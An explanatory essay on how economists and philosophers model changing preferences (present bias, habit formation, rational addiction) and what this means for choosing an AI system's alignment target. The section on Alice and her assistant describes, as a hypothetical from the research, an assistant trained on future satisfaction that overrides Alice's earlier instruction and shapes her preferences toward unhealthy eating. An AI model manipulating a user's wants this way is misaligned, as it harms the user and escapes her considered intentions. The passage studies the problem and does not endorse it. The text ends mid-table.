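# Models of preferences that change from within, and what AI systems should be aligned to

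## Preferences, how they change, and what an AI system is aligned to

A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative over another, such as tea over coffee or a job in Leeds over one in London. Preferences change. People grow out of foods, come to love a city they moved to reluctantly, and lose interest in careers they spent years training for. Economists and philosophers have modelled these changes since the 1950s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, face the same problem in a more practical form. Someone who uses an AI assistant for years will stop wanting some of the things they first asked it for, and the assistant may be part of the reason.

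### Preferences and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares two things. "Ana prefers coffee to tea" expresses a preference in this sense, but "Coffee is good" does not. Theorists write A ≻ B when a person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B when the person is indifferent between them. They usually also require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

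Real people break both rules, but transitivity still matters for preference change because changing one preference tends to change others. If someone who prefers hiking to reading and reading to television comes to prefer television to hiking, their preferences become circular unless another one also changes. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that a model of how preferences change often has to change several at once.

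Many economists have treated talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice, with no claim about what goes on in anyone's head. Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat a preference as a state of mind that guides choice. The second view is more useful for studying preference change because two people can change their behaviour in the same way for different reasons.

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that A ≻ B (A is preferred to B) exactly when u(A) > u(B). For choices without risk, any numbers that preserve this order work. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers also matter, and the standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

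Suppose Ana is deciding between a walk in the hills and a film. A dry walk has utility 10 for her, a wet walk 2, and the film 5 whatever the weather. The forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. The expected utility of the walk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is higher than the film's 5, so Ana prefers the walk.

### New information and new tastes

Now the forecast worsens to an 80 per cent chance of rain. The expected value of the walk drops to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so Ana prefers the film. Her ranking of the two plans has flipped only because her information changed; her feelings about dry walks, wet walks and films have not. The Stanford entry gives the everyday example of a shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing that, she may well stop preferring that toothpaste.

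Now suppose the forecast is the original one, but Ana likes hill walking less than she did, so a dry walk is worth only 6 to her. The expected utility of the walk is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and again she prefers the film. This is a fundamental preference change, a change in what a person wants that new information does not explain. An everyday example is a shopper who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another. Someone who saw Ana at the cinema could not tell from that alone whether the forecast or her taste had changed.

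New information can also cause a fundamental change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who learns by letter that someone they loved has died, and then loses all desire for company. Nothing in the letter is a reason to find parties dull, given what the person wanted before. The news caused the new preference without justifying it, so the change counts as fundamental. How often such changes happen is disputed, and George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists could do without them.

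A preference change is endogenous if the person's own choices, experiences or circumstances bring it about within the situation being modelled. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, by Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, gives the example of streets. A town builds cycle lanes, a resident who used to drive tries cycling because it is now quicker, and a year later she likes it for its own sake. A planner who ignores this change in her preferences can underestimate what the lanes are worth.

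An exogenous change in preferences comes from outside the model. For example, teenagers grow more sensitive to novelty and to their friends' approval whatever the transport department builds. Whether a change counts as exogenous depends on what the modeller includes. If a shopkeeper's model covers only prices and stock, the town's new fondness for bicycles is exogenous. Dietrich and List (2010) note that rational choice theory also usually treats preferences as given from outside, and as fixed.

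That assumption is convenient, but psychologists have plenty of evidence that it doesn't describe people accurately. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects much of it. After choosing between two options, people often come to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower, mostly when they had no strong view to begin with. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical.

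Some apparent changes in preference are only noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Their results cover 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The researchers repeated six of the scenarios, changing the order each time so that participants would not recognise them. On average, participants reversed their answer to an identical scenario about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the two patients' advantages were closely balanced.

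Probably not all of this was moral change, since few people change their ethics substantially in two weeks. Some participants seemed to settle into a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients. Others seemed to choose at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. An AI system should follow a considered change of view and ignore choices made from tiredness or inattention, but it can't easily tell them apart from a record of choices.

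### Rewards, policies and learning from people

Engineers give an AI system its goal in the form of a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes in training or planning. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. There is a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no need to look further back. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps over which rewards count. In the standard definition, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use as their starting point, the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards:

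$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here π is the policy, and R scores the move from state s_t to state s_{t+1} by way of action a_t.

The best policy can depend on the horizon. Suppose a meal-planning system can suggest cake, which earns a reward of 3 today and 0 tomorrow, when the user feels ill, or soup, which earns 2 on both days. Cake is best over a horizon of one day, but soup is best over two days because it earns a total of 4 rather than 3.

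In chess, a program can be rewarded for winning because the rules define a win. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for "a helpful reply", so developers estimate the reward from human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *T-POP* (2025) describes the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Next they collect people's rankings of alternative answers and fit a reward model, which predicts those rankings by giving each answer a score r. Finally they adjust the language model until its answers score well.

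The middle stage usually rests on a simple assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

When the scores are equal, people pick A half the time, and when A's score is one point higher, they pick it about 73 per cent of the time. The scores play the same role as Ana's utilities, except that a computer has inferred them from choices, often those of hired raters rather than the eventual user.

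### Why one fixed reward function

That formula gives an answer the same score regardless of who judges it or when. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most developers train a single reward model on everyone's pooled judgements, even though one person's criteria can shift as they gain experience.

Pooling choices from different times can produce a reward model that doesn't match the person's preferences at any of those times. Someone might pick salad over a burger nine times out of ten in January but only one time out of ten in June. If the data contains equal numbers of choices from each month, salad wins half the time overall, so the reward model gives the two foods equal scores. This represents the person as indifferent, although they had a clear preference in each month.

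Developers put up with the assumption that preferences are stable partly for mathematical reasons. A single reward function gives "the best policy" a definite meaning. If two reward functions disagree, there may be no policy that is best by both, and somebody has to decide which should prevail before optimising can start. Kanwal and Tran concede that stable preferences are what make formal modelling possible. Convenience and habit matter too, since it is much easier to ask people once than to keep asking. For many tasks the assumption also does no harm. For example, a person who wants a spreadsheet fixed will still want it fixed ten minutes later.

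Problems arise with longer use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that a deployed model optimises against "a static snapshot of preferences" while the user and the world change. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on the rankings directly, without a separate reward model. Developers can collect new rankings and retrain, but between retrainings, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes, the system has no live connection to the values behind its reward model.

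When people are asked can also distort the snapshot. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people give their ratings during the interaction, often before the consequences appear. Someone can approve of a diet plan when they read it and find out three weeks later that they cannot live with it.

Two other approaches loosen the assumption without removing it. Some companies train models on a written set of principles, often called a constitution, which they can revise. Tomašev and colleagues think a constitution that leaves room for judgement should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances than one made of strict rules. The other approach is personalisation, in which an assistant with a memory keeps updating its estimate of what its user wants. This deals with stale data, but it also makes the user's present wants the alignment target, meaning what the system is there to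 serve. When those wants conflict with earlier ones, it is unclear whether they should be the target.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example that shows the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

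Should the assistant follow Alice's earlier instruction or place the order she now wants? She has withdrawn the instruction, but she gave it for exactly this situation.

It would help to know why she changed her mind. Perhaps her doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, in which case the early Alice would presumably agree with her if given the same information. Perhaps she has come to care less about a long life and more about a pleasant one, which is a fundamental change. Or perhaps it is late at night and she is hungry. The message she types could be the same in all three cases, and current techniques for learning rewards do not separate them well. Carroll and colleagues note that hunger, mistaken beliefs and ordinary biases all end up in the learned scores along with genuine preferences. They would rather not count a change in beliefs or hunger as a change in someone's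 reward function, but they doubt that anyone can yet separate these cleanly.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that an AI system can avoid this problem by serving what Alice really wants, all things considered. To find that out, developers would need either a complete account of how her errors and moods distort her answers, or a way to question her when she is fully informed and perfectly calm, which no actual person ever is. She also may not have a single true ranking of preferences to find.

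A more technical approach is to include Alice's state of mind in the state of the Markov decision process and use a single reward function that depends on it. The mathematics allows this, but someone still has to decide whether to score a dinner in June by Alice's preferences in June or by those she had in January. The obvious option is to score each moment by her preferences at that moment, but this is a substantive choice and only one of the eight alignment targets that Carroll and colleagues compare.

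So far the problem resembles a dispute between two people who both have a claim on the same assistant. Societies have long experience with such disputes, and votes and compromises sometimes settle them. Alice's case is harder because the assistant can change one of the parties.

In the second half of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health led to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy under that objective is therefore to disregard her first request and routinely support her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly content and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified and called it manipulation.

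The developers still have to decide how the assistant may influence what Alice wants, because choosing which Alice to serve does not settle this. If they choose the later Alice, the assistant's own conduct helps to determine who she will be, and asking her afterwards whether she is happy with the result will not reveal a problem. Alice asked for help to become healthier, and part of that help might well be coming to like different food, so forbidding the assistant any effect on what she wants could rule out some of the help she asked for.

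## 1955 to 1976: planning when your own tastes will change

Alice told her assistant to refuse requests that she expected to make later. Economists worked out why a clear-headed person might want such an arrangement long before AI assistants existed. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) begins with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his crew to tie him down, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Ulysses knows he will want to go to the Sirens when he hears them, and he wants his crew to stop him.

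### Why people abandon their own plans

Strotz considered someone who has a fixed stock to use up by a fixed date, such as a traveller rationing fresh water on a sea voyage. Nothing about the future is uncertain, including what the traveller will enjoy. At each date τ, the traveller ranks plans by

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility of consuming that much on that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. The integral adds up the weighted utilities from date 0 to date T.

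The formula separates the effect of a date from the effect of how far away it is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. If that day is your birthday, the champagne is worth more then, whatever today's date is, and u captures this. If you care more about pleasures that are close, the champagne counts for more as the day approaches, and λ captures this.

As time passes, λ shifts along with the present, and the best plan for the remaining water usually changes too. The exception is λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, where each extra day of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Someone with these weights gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 in 1957 as they did in 1956, so they carry out the plan they made. Strotz saw no reason why people should naturally discount this way. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing whatever is close, and that parents and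 social pressure teach us to plan more evenly.

The simplest weights that overvalue the present count today's rewards in full and multiply all later ones by the same fraction. Economists call this present bias. Suppose the fraction is 0.6, and a person can have a reward of 10 on day 1 or 15 on day 2. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 6 and 9, and the person plans to wait for the 15. On day 1 the 10 counts in full, while the 15 is still worth only 9, so the person takes the 10. Someone who cut the value of a reward by a fifth for each day of delay would prefer the 15 on both days, by 9.6 to 8 on day 0 and by 12 to 10 on day 1.

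The present-biased person plans one thing and later prefers another without having learned anything new. This is called time inconsistency. Whether it is also a change of taste depends partly on how you describe it, because the person applies the same rule on both days but ranks the same two rewards differently. Strotz even wrote that "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function".

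### Ignoring the problem, binding oneself and planning around it

Some people never notice that they keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz called them spendthrifts. Later economists call them naive, because they assume that tomorrow they will still agree with today's plan.

A person who sees the conflict coming can try to bind themselves, which Strotz called precommitment. The binding can be partial. In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for taking the 10 is enough, because it brings the immediate reward below 9. On day 0 the person would give up anything less than 3, the difference between 9 and 6, to set up that penalty.

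Strotz saw many everyday examples of precommitment. He had the university pay his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. Savers joined Christmas clubs that paid poor returns. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suited people who wanted the army's discipline, but not immediately. These cases fit the theory but don't prove it, because some people just find a monthly income convenient. Strotz was more puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people willing to pay to keep their options open.

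People who cannot bind themselves can still use consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan they will not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Suppose the person in the example can also take 7 on day 0. A naive person turns it down because they expect to wait for the 15, which is worth 9 to them on day 0, but then takes the 10 on day 1. A sophisticated person, who predicts their own behaviour correctly, realises that waiting will lead to the 10, which is worth only 6 to them on day 0, so they take the 7. This is the best they can do by their day-0 preferences, although they end up with 7 and the naive person ends up with 10.

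To judge whether the sophisticated person is better off, economists would usually appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should settle what is good for them. Strotz argued that the principle has no meaning here, because someone who disagrees with their later self is in effect several people. He compared the situation to a family in which the eldest brother always controls the estate, and each year the eldest brother dies. Every head of the family has his favourites and may try to constrain the next.

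Strotz did suggest trusting people to divide things among future dates, as long as none of those dates was close. He thought Mr Smith could judge as well as anyone how to balance his interests in 1960 against those in 1970, and worried instead about decisions that bring him pleasure now but leave him worse off later. By this rule Alice's instruction carries some weight, because it concerned future meals, not one in front of her. However, Strotz would have allowed such commitments only if they began a couple of years later and nothing was uncertain, and Alice's doctor may yet revise the diagnosis. He also gave little argument for trusting people's choices about distant dates over their choices about near ones, and he thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

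### The potential addict

In Strotz's model, the passage of time is enough to turn one set of preferences into another. Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) examines a case in which the person's own choice does it. A potential addict is deciding whether to try a drug:

```
Now ──┬── abstain
      │
      └── start ──── Later ──┬── stop
                             │
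                             └── carry on (addiction)
```

Before starting, the person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop. Abstaining is their second choice and addiction their last. Once they start, the drug changes their tastes, and they prefer continuing to stopping. The preference change is endogenous because it happens only if they choose to start.

A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, which is the outcome they originally ranked last. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the later decision, sees that they would carry on, and abstains because the real choice is between abstaining and addiction. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a third type, the resolute chooser, who starts, then stops because that was the plan, and is the only one to get the outcome that all three wanted at the beginning.

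McClennen's main argument is that resolute people do better than people who bind themselves, because binding yourself takes money or effort. In the earlier example, someone who pays 2 for the penalty scheme gets the 15 but is 2 poorer, whereas a resolute person gets the 15 and keeps the 2. Even on day 1, a person would rather get the 15 without paying the fee.

Strotz had already rejected this way of thinking because it is irrational to obey a plan just because it looked best at an earlier date. The potential addict is a hard case for McClennen for the same reason. When the moment to stop arrives, the person prefers to carry on, and the only reason to stop is that they once decided to. They may also care about keeping to their plans, but if they care enough to stop, then they prefer stopping after all, and Hammond's description of their later tastes is wrong. There is also a psychological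 doubt, since a person who can keep a resolution about savings may be unable to keep one about heroin.

The sophisticated chooser's decision between two options can depend on a third that they neither want nor choose. If a doctor could make addiction impossible, removing the "carry on" branch, the sophisticated chooser would start the drug and then stop. With that branch available, they abstain. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes can produce both choices.

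### Temptation without changing tastes

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer found a way to explain such behaviour with stable preferences. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they modelled people as ranking menus, meaning sets of options from which they will choose later. A standard chooser never minds a longer menu, because they can ignore the extra items. Gul and Pesendorfer let a tempting item make a menu worse. Their central assumption is that if a person likes one menu at least as much as another, the two menus combined rank somewhere between them. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this gives each menu M the value

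$$U(M)=\max_{x\in M}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in M}v(y)$$

Here u measures how good an item is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the item with the highest total of u and v. Self-control lowers their utility by the gap in temptation between the most tempting item and the one they choose.

Suppose fruit has u = 10 and v = 1, and ice cream has u = 4 and v = 5. A café that serves only fruit is worth 10 + 1 − 1 = 10, and one that serves only ice cream is worth 4. In a café that serves both, the person chooses fruit, because its total of 11 is higher than ice cream's 9. That café is worth 11 − 5 = 6, which is 4 less than the fruit-only café because the person has to resist the ice cream. If the temptation of ice cream rises to v = 9, its total becomes 13 and the person chooses it. The café that serves both is then worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as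 the one that serves only ice cream.

An experiment could distinguish this account from Strotz's. Strotz's sophisticated person pays to avoid a temptation only if they expect to yield to it, while Gul and Pesendorfer's will also pay to avoid one they would resist.

The model also seems to remove the conflict between earlier and later selves, because the same u and v apply in the morning, when the person picks a café, and at lunch, when they order. But u represents what the person would choose if they could decide in advance, so treating it as the measure of what is good for them favours the preferences they have in advance, much as Strotz's practical suggestion did. The basic formula also doesn't cover the potential addict, whose tastes depend on past drug use, though Gul and Pesendorfer later extended it so that past use strengthens temptation.

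### Habits in everyday spending

Most habits are milder than addiction, and people rarely plan around them. Robert Pollak built a model of such habits in 1970. He started from an existing account of household spending, in which a person first buys a minimum required quantity of each good and then divides the remaining money among the goods in fixed proportions. Pollak let the minimum depend on what the person consumed in the previous period. As Zhu (1989), in *Measurement Elasticity of Consumption Goods with Dynamic Model*, sets out the rule, it amounts to

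$$\gamma_t = a + b\,x_{t-1}$$

Here γ_t is the minimum this period and x_{t−1} is the quantity consumed last period. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the habit, and a is the part of the minimum that does not depend on past consumption.

A person has £60 a week to spend on coffee and other goods. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, their minimum amount of coffee, γ, is half of last week's cups. Other goods have no minimum. After buying the minimum, the person spends a fifth of the remaining money on more coffee, so their weekly utility is 0.2 ln(x − γ) + 0.8 ln z, where x is cups of coffee, z is pounds spent on other goods and ln is the natural logarithm. They have settled at 10 cups a week at £2 a cup when the price falls to £1.

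| | Price of a cup | Minimum cups | Money left after the minimum | Cups bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | £2 | 5 | £50 | 10 |
| First week after | £1 | 5 | £55 | 16 |
| Second week after | £1 | 8 | £52 | 18.4 |
| Eventually | £1 | 10 | £50 | 20 |

In the first week, the minimum of 5 cups costs £5, and a fifth of the remaining £55 buys another 11. Those 16 cups raise the next week's minimum to 8, and consumption climbs until it settles at 20. Short-run demand at the new price is therefore 16 cups, and long-run demand is 20. If the price now goes back to £2, the person buys 14 cups in the first week, not 10. At the same income and price, the person buys different amounts depending on how much they bought before.

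A slow response to prices does not prove that tastes have changed. Zhu notes that people may also adjust slowly because contracts commit them to certain spending. A household that takes a year to cut its phone bill may be waiting for its contract to end.

The coffee drinker never considers that this week's cups will raise next week's minimum. Pollak (1975), in *The Intertemporal Cost of Living Index*, called this naive habit formation. It makes weekly spending easy to analyse but fits badly with planning over a lifetime. One way to combine the two is to assume that people expect their present tastes to last forever, which Pollak described as a "false and repeatedly falsified assumption". With rational habit formation, the person instead takes full account of how consumption now will affect tastes later, and ranks whole lifetimes by a function of the form

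$$U = W[V(X_1,X_0),\,V(X_2,X_1),\,\ldots,\,V(X_T,X_{T-1})]$$

Each V is the utility of one period's consumption given consumption in the previous period, and W combines these utilities into a single score. Theories of rational addiction later built on this idea.

### Long-run preferences as a measure of welfare

A cost of living index, one of Pollak's interests, compares how much money a person needs to reach the same level of satisfaction under two sets of prices. This requires a single preference ranking. If tastes depend on past consumption, the statistician has to choose between the person's tastes at different times by picking which past to base the ranking on. Pollak thought this choice had to depend on the purpose of the index because theory could not settle it.

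Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had proposed a solution in 1971. He was worried about a central result of economics, that under certain conditions competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The result assumes that tastes are fixed, and Albert and Hahnel quote him in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* asking whether it is still relevant when the economy influences what people want.

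He proposed judging welfare by long-run preferences. One pattern of consumption ranks above another if a person could move to it from the other in a series of steps, each of which seems an improvement at the time, with their tastes adjusting along the way. At £1 a cup, a coffee drinker who starts from 12 cups a week would choose 16.8 the next week, then 18.7, and eventually about 20. So 20 cups with £40 of other things ranks above 12 cups with £48 of other things.

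Once the coffee drinker in this example has settled into a habit, they spend a third of their money on coffee, whatever the price. Someone with fixed tastes and the utility function ⅓ ln x + ⅔ ln z would do the same, so this function represents the coffee drinker's long-run preferences. An observer who saw only settled behaviour could not tell the two people apart, and could use the function to judge whether a change in prices had made the coffee drinker better off.

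The idea has some appeal because people often undervalue what they have never lived with. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, von Weizsäcker wrote that society should not treat present preferences as final if they reflect short-sightedness or a "lack of imagination how a different world would look". He added that this did not entitle any group to dictate values to everyone else.

### Pollak's objections

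A long-run utility function may not exist. Pollak (1976), in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, studied models in which habits follow a linear rule and spending on each good is a linear function of income. He proved that a utility function can account for long-run demand only if that demand could have come from short-run utility that is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms for each good. The coffee example meets this condition. It might not if the pleasure of coffee depended on how much sugar the person had, and then their settled choices might not fit any single ranking.

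Von Weizsäcker had proved his result for only two goods and conjectured that it held for more. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that many theorists thought it could not be extended, and that nobody in economic theory followed it up. He eventually proved a version for any number of goods by adding an assumption about how tastes adapt.

Pollak's other objection would apply even if the long-run utility function always existed. Albert and Hahnel reproduce his example of a nonsmoker who would refuse to go straight to three packs of cigarettes a day, but would rather smoke half a pack than none. Once used to half a pack, they prefer a whole one, and by similar steps they reach three. They preferred each step when they took it, so the long-run utility function ranks three packs a day above not smoking. Pollak would not conclude that the smoker was better off.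 He took their willingness to reach three packs by small steps, but not all at once, as a sign that they did not understand how habits form.

Pollak pointed out that people come to like artichokes in the same way. Most of us would call that an acquired taste and be glad of it. The steps have the same form in both cases, so we cannot tell from a series of approved steps alone whether a person has discovered something good or drifted into something bad.

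An alternative is to ask whether the person would make the change if they took full account of its effect on their later tastes. Pollak considered this test but saw that, if people are naive about their habits, using it would mean judging their lives by preferences they never act on. He was tempted to use it anyway, but admitted that doing so would be paternalistic.

Suppose an economist scores each of the coffee drinker's settled ways of life by the weekly utility formula, with last week's cups equal to this week's. Then 12 cups and £48 of other things scores 3.46, and 20 cups and £40 scores 3.41, which reverses the ranking that von Weizsäcker's method gives. The deeper problem, as Pollak showed, is that such scores depend on something that can't be inferred from the person's choices. Each week the person takes last week's coffee as given, so adding a term that depends only on last week's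 coffee changes none of their decisions. But it can change the ranking. If the economist adds 0.01 for every cup drunk last week, 20 cups comes out ahead again.

Pollak concluded that economists need to know how people rank situations that include their habits, and that they cannot learn this from purchases. Albert and Hahnel accept his criticism of von Weizsäcker but think he gave up too early, because he treated past consumption as beyond the person's control. People often shape their tastes on purpose, and what they choose today becomes part of the past that shapes their later tastes. Albert and Hahnel prefer the approach of the economist Herbert Gintis, who argued that people have preferences about their own preferences, now usually called meta-preferences. For example, someone might want to care more about poetry because it is cheap and the people who love it seem to get a great deal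 from it. A smoker may wish to enjoy cigarettes less. The smoker's purchases would not show this wish, but the smoker could report it if asked. The wish may also fade as the habit takes hold, so the answer could depend on when someone asks.

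## 1977 onwards: habit and addiction explained with stable preferences

Pollak and von Weizsäcker disagreed about how to judge a life in which habits change tastes, but both accepted that habits change them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people. They took the Latin title, which means "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that there is nothing to dispute, because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually read the phrase as a warning that reason cannot settle disputes about taste.

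Stigler and Becker assumed stable preferences mostly for reasons of method. They thought that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped explaining it and left the problem to psychologists. They wanted economists to keep looking for changes in prices and incomes, including shadow prices, which are not listed in any market.

### Music, heroin and hidden prices

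In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they really want, which the theory calls commodities. A concertgoer, for example, uses a ticket, an evening and some knowledge of music to produce "music appreciation". Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time a particular person needs to produce one more unit.

Suppose a listener values an hour of her time at £12. As a beginner she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of Bach, so each unit costs her £6. After a year of listening she gets 4 units from an hour, so each costs £3. She now consumes more appreciation because it is cheaper, though her ranking of appreciation against everything else hasn't changed.

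With heroin, by contrast, the commodity is euphoria, and past use makes it more expensive. Say a £20 dose first gives 10 units of euphoria, at £2 each, and later gives only 5, at £4 each. If the user cuts back only from 10 units to 8, they need 1.6 doses instead of one, so they take more heroin but get less euphoria. If they had cut back to 4 units, they would have needed only 0.8 of a dose. Stigler and Becker therefore thought that insensitivity to price causes heroin addiction, whereas most people assume the reverse.

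They explained ordinary routine in a similar way. A shopper who keeps going back to the same shop may seem loyal but may only be saving the cost of looking around. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the price at the chosen shop drifts up by a fraction d with each purchase, the cheapest policy is to search once every √(2C/dp) purchases. With a £2 search, a £4 item and a drift of 1 per cent, that is once every ten purchases.

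Advertising is harder to explain with stable tastes, because it seems meant to change what people want. Stigler and Becker argued that an advertisement changes how much of a commodity, such as prestige, a buyer expects to get from a necklace. The expected price of prestige falls, so the buyer wants the necklace more. They allowed that the expectation might be false. A consumer with stable tastes can therefore still be fooled into buying things, and stable tastes alone do not show that people's purchases are good for them.

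### Whether the explanation is better than a change of taste

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. Critics have mostly granted that one can always construct an account with stable tastes, but they question whether doing so is worthwhile.

To keep tastes fixed, the economist has to assume that people care about euphoria or social distinction, that past use affects the cost of producing them in a particular way, and that demand has the right sensitivity to price. None of these is easy to observe. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) objected that such assumptions can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by evidence.

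Dietrich and List made a related objection. A theorist who describes the alternatives in enough detail can model any change of preference as a response to new information. But the person in the model must then have beliefs and preferences about a far larger set of possibilities, and it is hard to believe that anyone does.

Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts on the brain, and they take preferences to be brain states. It would be surprising if a drug altered the brain, which produces our wants, but changed no basic want. The same argument applies to growing up. They also point out that a model in which tastes can change usually includes the stable-taste model as a special case, so it is at least as general. But they think Stigler and Becker were right to distrust easy appeals to taste. Someone who attributes the disappearance of shoulder pads to a change of taste may never notice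 that people wear new fashions to stand out, and that shoulder pads no longer made anyone stand out once everyone wore them.

This last argument is strongest where a mechanism is known. With heroin, we have direct reason to think that wants change. With music, listening skill also grows, as most listeners would recognise. Probably wants and skill both change in many cases, and nobody can separate the two effects by counting how many concert tickets people buy.

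### A stock of past consumption

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave the idea the form that economists still use. A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of a habit-forming good, such as cigarettes, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the habit stock, a number that summarises past consumption of c. The stock follows the rule

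$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

The dot means rate of change. Consumption adds to the stock, which decays at the rate δ. If δ = 0.5, someone who smokes 10 cigarettes a day ends up with a stock of 20, because at that level decay cancels what they add.

Preferences are stable in the sense that the function u never changes. But someone with a large S may want a cigarette more than the money it costs, even though they preferred the money a year earlier. In the terms used so far, their preference between a cigarette and £1 has changed endogenously, while their ranking of whole lifetimes has stayed the same. Pollak's rational habit formation had the same structure.

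The person maximises utility over a lifetime, discounting the future at a constant rate σ. These are the weights that Strotz had singled out as the ones that never lead people to abandon a plan. For someone with a long life ahead who discounts at the market interest rate, the best plan satisfies

$$u_c(t) = \mu p - \int_t^{\infty} e^{-(\sigma+\delta)(\tau-t)}\,u_S(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The left side is the extra utility from a little more consumption now. On the right, p is the market price and μ converts money into utility. The integral adds up the effect of today's consumption on all later utility through the stock. For a harmful good u_S is negative, so the whole right side, which Becker and Murphy called the full price, is higher than the shop price. (They also included lost earnings, which matter more to a pilot who drinks than to a janitor.)

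Suppose each unit of stock lowers the person's utility by 0.11 per period, and σ = 0.05. One more cigarette then lowers future utility by 0.11/(σ + δ). This is 0.2 if δ = 0.5 and 0.44 if δ = 0.2, because the damage lasts longer when δ is lower.

### When past consumption leads to more consumption

A larger stock makes the next cigarette more attractive to a smoker who looks ahead, because they crave it. It can also discourage them from smoking it, because the harm from each extra unit may grow as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy called a good potentially addictive for a person if the effect of craving is stronger, so that consuming more now leads them to consume more later. Economists call this adjacent complementarity.

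To find out when it happens, they approximated utility near a steady state by a quadratic function. Three of its coefficients matter. The craving effect, α_cs, is how much a unit of stock raises the marginal utility of consumption. The other two, α_cc and α_ss, are negative. α_cc measures how fast the enjoyment from extra consumption falls as consumption rises, and α_ss measures how fast the harm grows as the stock rises.

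Differentiating the condition for the best plan with respect to time, and replacing c with Ṡ + δS, gives an equation in the stock alone:

$$\ddot S - \sigma \dot S - BS = \text{constant}, \qquad B = \delta(\sigma+\delta) + \frac{\alpha_{ss}}{\alpha_{cc}} + (\sigma+2\delta)\frac{\alpha_{cs}}{\alpha_{cc}}$$

One of its two solutions grows too fast to be the best plan. The other gives consumption as a straight-line function of the stock, where S* is the steady-state stock:

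$$c = (\delta+\lambda)S - \lambda S^{*}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma - \sqrt{\sigma^2+4B}}{2}$$

Consumption rises with the stock if δ + λ is positive. Substituting for λ and B turns that into

$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,\alpha_{cs} > -\alpha_{ss}$$

Take σ = 0.05, α_cs = 1, α_ss = −0.8 and α_cc = −2, and compare fast decay with slow decay.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
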